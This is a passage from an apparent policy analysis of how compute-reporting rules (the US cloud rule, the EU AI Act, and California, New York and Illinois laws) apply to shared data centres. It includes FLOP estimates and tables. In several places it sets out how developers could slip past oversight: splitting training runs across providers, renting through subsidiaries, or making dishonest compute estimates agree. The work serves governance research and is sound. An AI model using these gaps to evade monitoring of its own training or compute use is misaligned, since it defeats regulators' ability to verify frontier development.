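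Reporting and verification by the provider work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies with different interests. Heim and colleagues concede that a developer with its own data centres has little reason to police itself, and that close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. For these cases they suggest whistleblower schemes, stricter regulation of the provider or direct inspection by the regulator.

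### What the definition assumes about the building

Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for developing and deploying AI. They never discuss colocation. In a footnote, they say they focus on "the entities that own and operate data centers", and on legal entities rather than physical sites. They also describe providers as housing chips in their own facilities and supplying the land, power, cooling and connectivity. They evidently mean a company that controls everything from the land to the cluster software.

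Taken literally, the footnote covers a landlord such as Vantage, which owns and operates data centres, but not CoreWeave or Oracle, which lease nearly all of their sites. Yet Heim and colleagues list Oracle among the leading providers, and they cite the privacy policies of CoreWeave and Fluidstack as evidence of what providers know about their customers. Owning the building therefore can't be the test. The main definition works better because CoreWeave and Oracle make computing resources available even in buildings they lease. A landlord that supplies only space, power, cooling and security doesn't make computing resources available, so it isn't a compute provider.

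The four roles lead to the same conclusion. A landlord can do part of the securer's job, since locks, cameras and guards are among the things providers supply, but it can't update the software on a tenant's chips or isolate one customer's network from another's. Its records cover only its tenants. In the hypothetical building of case C, the landlord can verify Tenant 2's identity because Tenant 2 rents from it. It also knows that Tenant 2 runs an AI cloud, but not who that cloud's customers are.

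The difference matters most for enforcement. A cloud company can suspend one account and leave the rest running, but the landlord would have to cut the power to Tenant 2's hall, which would stop the work of perhaps hundreds of customers in order to stop one. That might be justified in an emergency, but it would be a poor response to a missed filing deadline.

Heim and colleagues also define companies that supply computing mainly to themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by calling its use internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. A tenant that trains on its own chips in case B is therefore its own compute provider, as is Tenant 1 in case C. At these sites, the developer is responsible for checking itself.

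The landlord is then the only company on the site that is independent of the training run. Heim and colleagues' reasoning implies that an outside witness is most useful in this situation, although they don't propose the landlord for this role. The landlord would be an imperfect witness, because its income depends on the tenant and it sees very little of what the machines do. Still, the need for an outside witness is a better argument for giving landlords some duty than a broader reading of "provider" that includes them.

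Legislators can regulate landlords by naming them in the law. Heim and colleagues mention a European energy directive that requires the owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing capacity to report their energy performance. The building in case C has 200 times that capacity, and the directive can be applied to it without deciding whether its landlord provides compute.

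### The Commerce Department's cloud rule

The main American attempt to regulate compute providers is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It drew on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move on to new ones. Executive Order 14110, the source of the cluster rule, added the training of large AI models.

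The proposal covered US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means renting out running machines on which customers install their own software. Each provider would need a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity. It would also log the internet addresses the customer used to access the account. The same checks would apply to beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and would certify their programs to the Department every year.

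The AI provision required a provider to report whenever a foreign person transacted with it to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The Department would later publish technical conditions defining such models, which could include an amount of computation. A provider had to report what it knew, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that a fact was highly probable and wilful avoidance of facts.

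The rule stopped applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. At Colossus 1, SpaceX would have had to check Anthropic's status and the nationality of any individual with a large stake in it. If all of them were US persons, SpaceX would have had nothing to report, however large the training run.

Whether a data-centre landlord is a compute provider depends on the definition of an IaaS product. An IaaS product is a product or service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software it chooses. The customer typically doesn't control most of the underlying hardware but does control the operating system and applications. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this definition "intentionally expansive" in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of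 Artificial Intelligence*.

In its explanatory preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security broadened the term further to cover every service in which a customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware that the customer does not manage. The bureau's examples include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, and services that translate domain names into numerical addresses. Companies that only register domain names are excluded because they supply no computing resource. The preamble does not mention colocation, and neither does its summary of the 21 comments the Department received on an earlier notice in 2021.

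### Testing the definition on four businesses

**Space and power.** A landlord that rents out only halls and electricity most likely falls outside the rule. Its tenants manage their own hardware, so they don't need a third party to give them access to it. The preamble also describes IaaS as sparing customers the direct cost of running and maintaining servers, which colocation tenants bear themselves. A regulator could stretch "fundamental computing resource" to cover electricity, but tenants install their operating systems on their own servers, not on anything the landlord supplies.

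The word "networks" makes it harder to tell whether a landlord is covered, because colocation providers commonly sell connectivity and a network connection is on the list of resources. The bureau said that services that translate domain names were covered, even though customers don't normally install software of their own choosing on them. So the fact that a customer can't run software on a cable may not be enough to exclude connectivity. A landlord that sold internet access along with its racks would have had reason to ask for clarification.

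A landlord does not become a compute provider by offering the remote-hands maintenance included in many colocation agreements. The definition covers "managed" services, in which the provider takes responsibility for some configuration or maintenance, but a managed service must first be an IaaS product. A technician who replaces a failed drive in the tenant's own server has not provided the tenant with processing or storage. If the landlord also supplied the servers, it would be a compute provider.

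Some companies rent out entire machines without installing any software, which is called "bare metal" service. The rule names this as a covered service, but it fits poorly with the theory behind the four roles, because the customer is responsible for all the software and the provider sees less of what happens inside the machine. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network. A landlord that sells only space and power may neither control the network nor see what happens inside the machines.

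A company set up by a lender to lease chips to a developer is harder to classify. It supplies hardware that can process data, which fits part of the definition. But Anthropic runs the TPUs it leases, so it presumably bears the maintenance and operating costs that IaaS customers avoid. On balance, such a lease looks more like financing than a cloud service, though the rule doesn't state this.

A US company that resells cloud capacity itself counts as an IaaS provider, so if CoreWeave supplies Microsoft and Microsoft resells the capacity to a developer, both are providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have excused CoreWeave from verifying an American customer such as Microsoft, but not if Microsoft resold part of the account to a foreign person. Both companies might then have had to identify the same foreign developer.

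The rule would apply to a foreign reseller through its American supplier, which would have to make sure that the reseller ran an adequate identification program and pass on the reseller's reports of large training runs. In Executive Order 13984, "lessee or sub-lessee" refers to people who lease IaaS products, so a tenant that sublets part of its floor to another company is not a reseller.

The following table compares the rule with the definition in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

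| Company | Compute provider for Heim and colleagues? | IaaS provider under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer on its own campus (case A) | Yes, it supplies itself | No, it has no customer |
| Tenant training on its own chips (cases B and C) | Yes, it supplies itself | No, it has no customer |
| Landlord supplying space and power | No | Probably not |
| Landlord that also offers remote hands | No | Probably not |
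| Company renting out whole servers | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company in a leased building (case D) | Yes | Yes |
| US reseller of cloud capacity | Probably | Yes |
| Foreign reseller | Probably | No, but its US supplier must supervise it |
| Lender's vehicle leasing out chips | Unclear | Probably not |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of how many firms the rule would affect suggests that the rule does not cover data-centre landlords. The Bureau counted about 25 core IaaS providers and, for its upper limit, added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though it admitted that most of them probably sold no IaaS. Since it included these resellers out of caution, it would presumably have included landlords too if it had thought the rule might cover them.

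Leaving landlords out creates a gap, though. Suppose Tenant 1 in case C is a foreign company with no American office or subsidiary. If it rented 42,900 chips from an American cloud company and trained a large enough model, the cloud company would have to report it. If it bought the same chips and installed them in the same building, nobody would have to report it under this rule, because it would have no IaaS provider. The landlord would know the tenant was foreign, and might know it had brought AI hardware, but would have no duty to tell anyone.

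It is hard to say how often this would happen, since many foreign tenants would lease through a US subsidiary. But the example shows that the rule treats two very similar training runs differently because of who owns the chips.

### Objections and replies

The 2021 comments came before the AI provisions, but most of the disagreements in them still apply. Many commenters wanted the definition of a provider to be as broad as possible, while others feared that it would include companies selling finished software or software platforms. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a broad definition and then asked the public which products fell within it, which gave companies near the boundary little assurance about whether they were covered.

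The bureau accepted one objection from commenters, that including the foreign subsidiaries of American companies would exceed the 2021 order, and agreed to leave them out. An American cloud company's subsidiary could therefore rent out its own chips in a leased hall abroad without being a provider under the rule. If it resold its parent's service, it would be a foreign reseller instead.

Commenters also expected the rule to be expensive. The Department estimated its cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a range too wide to be of much use in deciding whether the rule was worth it. The average cost per firm was about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected each identity check to take about 20 minutes. To reduce the burden, it let providers design programs to suit their size and risks, dropped the idea of verifying national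 identification numbers, and allowed small resellers to adopt their suppliers' programs. Providers with good security practices could apply for an exemption from the identification duties, but not from reporting large training runs.

Supporters of compute oversight have a simpler answer to the complaint about cost: check fewer customers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that critics called the plan to verify all foreign customers ineffective, intrusive and bad for American competitiveness, and they don't defend it. Their own proposal covers only customers with enough computing power for frontier AI. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the chip's 16-bit peak rate, with the same run length and utilisation, the figure is about 38,000, but few customers rent even that many. Their proposal would also cover American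 developers, whom the cloud rule left out.

A threshold still has to account for time, because a customer that rented Tenant 2's entire hall of 21,400 chips would need about 160 days to reach 10^26 operations on the same assumptions. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, so that a customer cannot stay below the limit by training for two months with one company and then moving to another.

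When computing power is sold through a reseller, the company with the machines may not have the customer's details. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign resellers might not track customers' identities, and it could not estimate how many such resellers there were because only their suppliers knew. Under the proposal, a supplier would have ten days to produce a reseller's written program on request, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem. Both powers are reasonable, but a written program describes how a reseller checks its customers and does not list them. In a chain of several companies, the Department would depend on each one to pass information upwards honestly, and the landlord would not be part of that chain.

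Providers also depend on what customers tell them. Under the rule, a provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be American, and would rely on customers to report new beneficial owners. Some commenters thought this would fail because malicious users know how to evade identity checks. Heim and colleagues accept that customers can fake names, addresses and internet locations, and that AI makes it easier to forge documents. But they argue that a provider with only a few very large customers can investigate each one, for example by commissioning an intelligence report on its owners.

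This reply is fairly convincing for large accounts. An attacker can pay for a single server with a stolen credit card, but nobody rents 20,000 chips that way. The greater risk at that scale is that a genuine company is acting for somebody else, which only an investigation of its ownership and funding would reveal. A landlord negotiating a twenty-year lease has similar reasons to investigate its tenant, but that investigation would cover only the tenant.

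A customer could also divide a run among providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. Heim and colleagues think that a well-chosen threshold makes this impractical. If the threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, the customer would have to find more than ten suppliers and make their machines work together. This argument depends on regulators raising the threshold only as fast as the largest models grow. It is weaker when a developer wants a model only slightly above the threshold, because two suppliers could be enough. Those suppliers might be tenants of the same landlord, who would have no way of knowing that they shared a customer.

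Finally, commenters warned that foreign customers would switch to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues share this concern and consider international agreement essential. They suggest that the United States and its allies could make access to advanced chips conditional on joining a common scheme, but admit that this could damage the American chip industry.

### The cloud rule and remote access since 2024

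The Commerce Department had not finalised the cloud rule by January 2025, when the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for requiring reports on training runs and identity checks by foreign resellers. The duty to verify foreign customers came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. The Department could in principle finalise that part alone, but it would then learn only which foreigners rent American servers, not which of them train large models.

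Congress has also considered regulating the same customers through export controls. These controls restrict shipments of advanced chips, but a company abroad can rent time on the same chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such remote use too. When the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, it still needed the Senate's approval. Like the environmental reporting bill, it will lapse in January 2027 if it has not become law.

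The effect on leased data centres would depend largely on how the Department defined remote access. A control on using chips over a network could apply to a foreign tenant that operates its own machines in Texas from an office abroad, a case the cloud rule would not have covered. The landlord would probably not know where the tenant's engineers were logging in from.

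## The developer's duty to report a training run

Neither the cluster rule nor the cloud rule took effect. The AI laws that apply in December 2026, or will apply from January 2027, put their duties on the developer, whoever owns the data centre. That makes sense where several companies share a site, since usually only the developer can tell which jobs belong to one run. But the authority then learns of the run from the company with the most reason not to disclose it.

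### Europe's notification rule

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

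The duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model provider may rent every chip it uses, so it need not be a compute provider. A developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties whether the data centre it trains in is in Texas or France.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a model provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing power a model will use before pre-training, the long initial stage in which the model learns its general abilities. They can do this because they allocate machines well before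 that stage starts. A developer whose estimate is above 10^25 has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its use of computing power, because later training could take the model over the threshold.

The notification must give the amount of computation to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The list of contents is not exhaustive, but it does not include the site, the owner of the chips or the cloud company. The Commission could therefore receive an accurate notification about a run at Abilene without learning that Oracle or Crusoe was involved.

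As a general rule, the European Commission says developers should count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that another model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, exploratory experiments that only teach its staff something, or the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. It also does not have to count recomputation, which means repeating some calculations to save memory.

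These exclusions matter for verification because the chips are just as busy during a safety test as during training. Even with perfect usage logs, a cloud company would tend to overestimate the total that counts under the law unless the developer told it what each job was for.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. On 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security and others about copyright and training data. The law lets the Commission send such requests to model providers and evaluate the model itself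 if the answer is inadequate, but neither power is directed at the data-centre operator.

The Act may still affect data-centre operators indirectly. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and, where appropriate, its physical infrastructure. A developer that leases its site can do this only by agreeing terms with the operator that controls physical and network access. The operator would then owe a duty to the developer under the lease, but still none to the Commission.

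Critics of the threshold say that it is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold. Raising it would leave fewer runs to check, which is attractive when each check may involve a landlord, a cloud company and a developer. It would also exempt many of the developers whose training runs fit into part of a colocation building.

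### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws). A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

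Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much computation a run used, when it began or where it took place. California uses the threshold to decide which developers have duties, and those duties are about risk. Of the four rules described here, only the European one clearly requires a developer to report the size of the run.

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the Act's risk frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The location of a leased data centre could therefore matter, because a developer that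 trained a model in New York would presumably be developing it there even if it had no customers in the state.

New York also comes closer than California to having a register. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its ownership if it is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Companies must renew it every two years, and the department may consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could perhaps use this power to ask developers where they train and whose machines they use, but it would be harder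 to extend a law about developers to data-centre operators.

Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It follows the other two laws closely but adds an annual independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a few models exceed 10^26 today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

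| Law | Threshold | Who has the duty | What the authority receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Company that puts the model on the EU market | Estimated computation and method | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer | Disclosure statement, incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
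| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Developer | Disclosure statement, incident reports | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The European provisions and California's definitions and reporting duties place no obligation on a landlord or cloud company as such. Law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois laws describe none either. A cloud company that trains a large enough model of its own does have duties, but as a developer. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

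The American penalties are small compared with the cost of the machines. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same structure as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Anthropic pays about $1 million in rent every 35 minutes at Colossus 1. A large developer probably has more to fear from bad publicity than from the fine, while a company the public has never heard of has less to fear from either.

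### The thresholds in the shared building

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak rate and U is utilisation, the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. In case C, Tenant 1 has 42,900 H100s. Each has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. For 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is:

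42,900 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The next table compares Tenant 1 with a customer that rents all of Tenant 2's chips.

| | Tenant 1 | Customer using all of Tenant 2's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 42,900 | 21,400 |
| Total after 90 days | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Time to reach 10^25 | About 7 days | About 14 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 | About 68 days | About 137 days |

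Tenant 1's run exceeds all four thresholds, although its cluster was too small to report under the cluster rule. The run by Tenant 2's customer exceeds only the European threshold. If the customer doesn't plan to offer its model in the EU, then neither it, Tenant 2 nor the landlord has anything to report.

The European threshold is low enough to affect much smaller tenants. At the same utilisation, about 3,250 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, using less than 5 MW of the building's 100 MW of computing load. The table also shows why the Commission wants an estimate before training starts. Tenant 1 would pass the threshold after a week. If its developer waited until the first day of training to make the estimate, then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the run would already be well beyond 10^25 FLOP.

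The result depends heavily on utilisation. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would bring Tenant 1 to about 1.6 × 10^26. At 30%, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the American thresholds. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. SB 53's definition has no such margin, so a developer close to 10^26 could conclude in good faith that it was above or below the threshold.

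Precision affects the total just as it affected the cluster's peak rate. The Commission counts all operations regardless of precision, and California counts integer operations too. So if Tenant 1 trained at 8-bit precision with the same utilisation, its total would be about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

The Commission's other method works from the model's design. For many dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training. Tenant 1's run would be enough to train a dense model with a trillion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens. An authority could ask for both estimates and compare them. That would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could adjust both estimates to agree, since it supplies the figures for each.

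### Whether auditors may examine leased sites

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its risk framework. The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols. The auditor must also be suitably experienced, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

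This wording most naturally covers documents and data. An auditor could ask for cloud invoices, usage records or the lease, although the confidentiality terms in many leases might cause a dispute. The auditor could also argue that it needs to visit the data centre. If a developer's framework promises to protect unreleased model weights, locks and visitor logs are relevant to whether the developer keeps that promise.

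Even if the auditor wins that argument, the duty to give access belongs to the developer, which cannot give access to a building it doesn't control. A developer that owns its campus can let the auditor in. In case C, Tenant 1 can take the auditor into its own hall if the landlord's rules allow visitors, but not into the rooms that house the power equipment. A customer of Tenant 2 would need permission from both Tenant 2 and the landlord. The law therefore seems to give an auditor no independent right to enter a leased site, and developers that expect audits would be wise to negotiate access before they sign a contract.

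A more basic limitation is that only companies that accept they are large frontier developers will hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly claims to be below 10^26 will never have an audit that could reveal the error. California's Department of Technology may help, because from January 2027 it must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is above the threshold.

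Other American audit proposals are less advanced. MultiState notes that New York's legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law directs officials to study the idea.

Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had been law in Europe since August 2025. The Associated Press reported that later in September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed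 a White House accord promising internal controls and an external auditor.

The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives auditors no right to enter any site. Signatories can invite auditors into buildings they control. Oracle, CoreWeave and TeraWulf did not sign, and an auditor hired by OpenAI would still need permission from Oracle, and probably from Oracle's landlord, to inspect the machines at Abilene.

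### What counts as one run

The European and Californian developer laws count the computation that went into a model, whereas the cluster rule grouped machines by the cables connecting them. Under both laws, the total doesn't depend on the building, the landlord or the cloud company, so a developer that moves to another site halfway through training must still count the computation done at the first.

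Suppose Tenant 1 pre-trains a model on its own chips for 60 days, then rents Tenant 2's hall for 45 days for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. At 40% utilisation, the two stages use about 8.8 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each is below 10^26, but the total is about 1.2 × 10^26. Tenant 2 would know only about the 45 days in its hall. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so Tenant 1 would be a frontier developer. The European rule also combines the two stages, because it treats any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model.

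A developer may still calculate different compute totals for the same model under Californian and European rules. The European Commission explicitly includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, while SB 53 does not mention it. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP to generate such data must include that compute in its European estimate but could plausibly leave it out when checking whether California's law applies.

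The rules differ more when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifying company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A customer with all of Tenant 2's chips would reach that amount in less than five days. It would then have to notify the Commission, because the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too.

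SB 53 is less clear when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone, so on a literal reading the model could have no frontier developer. In Europe, the first company would already have duties, because its original model is well above 10^25 FLOP. The second would not become a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute.

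The duty to report falls on the model's provider. When a consortium develops a model in Europe, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. If one company hires another to develop a model and markets it under its own name, the hiring company must report. It may have seen none of the training, so its contract with the company that trains the model needs to require a record of the computation.

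The definitions in California's statute include no rule for consortia. They combine the revenue of affiliated companies to decide whether a developer is large, but they don't say whether to combine the computing power those companies use. The sensible reading is that each partner in a joint run has "used" all the computing power that went into it. A regulator could adopt that reading without knowing who owned which chips, but stating it in the statute would be safer.

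### Training across several sites

These rules for adding up computation matter more when a training run is spread across several data centres. Google reported in *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023) that it trained its largest Gemini model this way. Google owned all the chips, so one company could still measure the whole run.

The start-up Prime Intellect divided ownership much further. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes training one model on machines from 30 independent suppliers on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The project shows that many owners can contribute to one run, but at less than a hundredth of the European threshold, it was too small to show that they can do so at the scale regulators care about.

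Epoch AI argued in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a developer could spread a 10 GW run across about two dozen sites. This is an engineering estimate, not a demonstration, and it assumes somebody builds fast links between the sites. A company that pays for such links probably planned the run as a whole and knows its total size.

Anthropic's software for spreading work over several suppliers' chips is a commercial step in this direction. The software could just as well be sending separate jobs to separate suppliers, so it does not establish that any single training run has spanned two of them. However, a regulator could not rule out such a run from one supplier's records.

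### Whether pooled records could reveal a divided run

If no single compute provider can see the whole run, an authority could collect usage records from every provider involved. There seems to be no public trial of this, so the case for it relies on reasoning about what the records contain.

A developer could rent Tenant 2's 21,400 chips and the same number from a cloud company in another landlord's building. After 90 days at 40% utilisation, each provider would have supplied about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither would have a customer above 10^26 FLOP, but their pooled records would show that the developer had used about 1.3 × 10^26. The authority would need to know that both accounts belong to the same customer, which is straightforward if the developer rents under its own name. If it rents through subsidiaries or resellers, matching the accounts depends on how well each provider has checked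 who its customers are.

The pooled total is an upper limit on the size of any run the customer conducted on those rented machines. If it is below the threshold, the authority can end its inquiry. If it is above, the customer could have conducted a reportable run, trained several smaller models, or used the chips to serve a finished one. Heavy traffic between the two sites would make a shared run more likely, though companies also move data between sites for ordinary reasons such as backup.

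This test is therefore much better at finding unknown developers than at checking known ones. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, thirty times the American threshold. Its pooled total would always be far above the threshold, so it would be almost no help in checking whether the developer had reported every run. A little-known company that had reported nothing, but whose combined accounts passed 10^26 FLOP, would be worth contacting.

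Pooling also raises a legal problem, because compute providers would be sharing confidential information about customers they compete for. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver suggests that AI companies already worry about the legal risk of coordinating with competitors. Providers could avoid most of this risk by sending their records separately to the authority, which would then match them. But none of the four developer laws appears to require providers to send anything, so an authority would need new legislation or voluntary cooperation.

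Even complete records from every cloud company would leave out machines that developers own. If Tenant 1 trains on its own 42,900 chips and rents more elsewhere, the pooled records cover only the rented chips. The only outside company with regular information about the chips Tenant 1 owns is its landlord, which has the lease and perhaps power-meter readings.

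## What each party can measure

An authority would want to know five things about Tenant 1, the developer with 42,900 chips in the invented building of case C: whether the AI chips exist, whether they are busy, whether they are training a model, how much computation they perform, and for whom. It could learn only part of this from the landlord's power readings. Every company on a shared site keeps some relevant records, mostly to send bills and keep the machines running. The table shows what the authority could learn from each company's records if that company is honest.

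| Question | Landlord | Compute provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the AI chips exist? | Perhaps, from deliveries and repairs | Yes, for the machines it rents out | Yes, for the machines it uses |
| Are they busy? | Roughly, from power | Yes | Yes |
| Are they training? | No, with ordinary meters | Probably, from patterns of use | Yes |
| How much computation? | A rough estimate | A firm upper limit, often a good estimate | Yes, across all its sites |
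| For whom? | Only its own tenant | Only its own customer | Yes |

### The landlord's records

Colocation landlords often measure power and cooling closely because their contracts attach penalties to both. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes software that predicts breaches of these contracts half an hour ahead. In its example contract, the landlord averages power use over five minutes, and temperature and humidity over fifteen. The customer gets a credit on its monthly bill when readings fall outside the agreed range. The lower of the two power limits is 30 kW, roughly what 21 H100s draw, so a landlord with such a contract records even quite small loads.

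Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so cooling readings are a useful check on the power meter but give no further information about what the chips compute.

The landlord's other records are less complete. Delivery records may show that AI servers arrived, if someone noted the contents. A remote-hands ticket may name the model of a machine that a technician repaired. Entry logs identify visitors, and cabling plans show which cross-connects link one tenant to another. These records can establish that a tenant has AI chips, but they will rarely give a reliable count. In case B, a tenant that runs the whole building may hold all of these records itself.

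According to Thapliyal, large-scale training happens in hyperscale facilities, while colocation customers increasingly lease space to run finished models. If so, most AI tenants in a building like case C would have no training run to report. But Thapliyal gives no figures, and the distinction doesn't hold at sites such as Abilene, where a hyperscale company is probably a tenant.

### From megawatts to FLOP

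An authority that has only a power reading can estimate computation in two steps. It divides the computing load, P, by the power each chip draws, p, to get the number of chips:

N = P / p

It then multiplies N by the duration, each chip's peak rate and utilisation, as in the European Commission's hardware-based method.

For the whole building in case C, 100 MW at 1.4 kW per chip implies about 71,400 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the result is:

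71,400 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Tenant 1's run used about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so an estimate based on the building's meter is two-thirds too high. The error grows if the authority reads the meter at the grid connection, which also supplies the cooling. A load of 120 to 150 MW there would give an estimate of 2.6 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Separate meters for each tenant give the following estimates.

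| Meter | Computing load | Implied H100s | Implied FLOP in 90 days | Actual equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 60 MW | 42,900 | 1.3 × 10^26 | One developer's cluster |
| Tenant 2 | 30 MW | 21,400 | 6.6 × 10^25 | An AI cloud |
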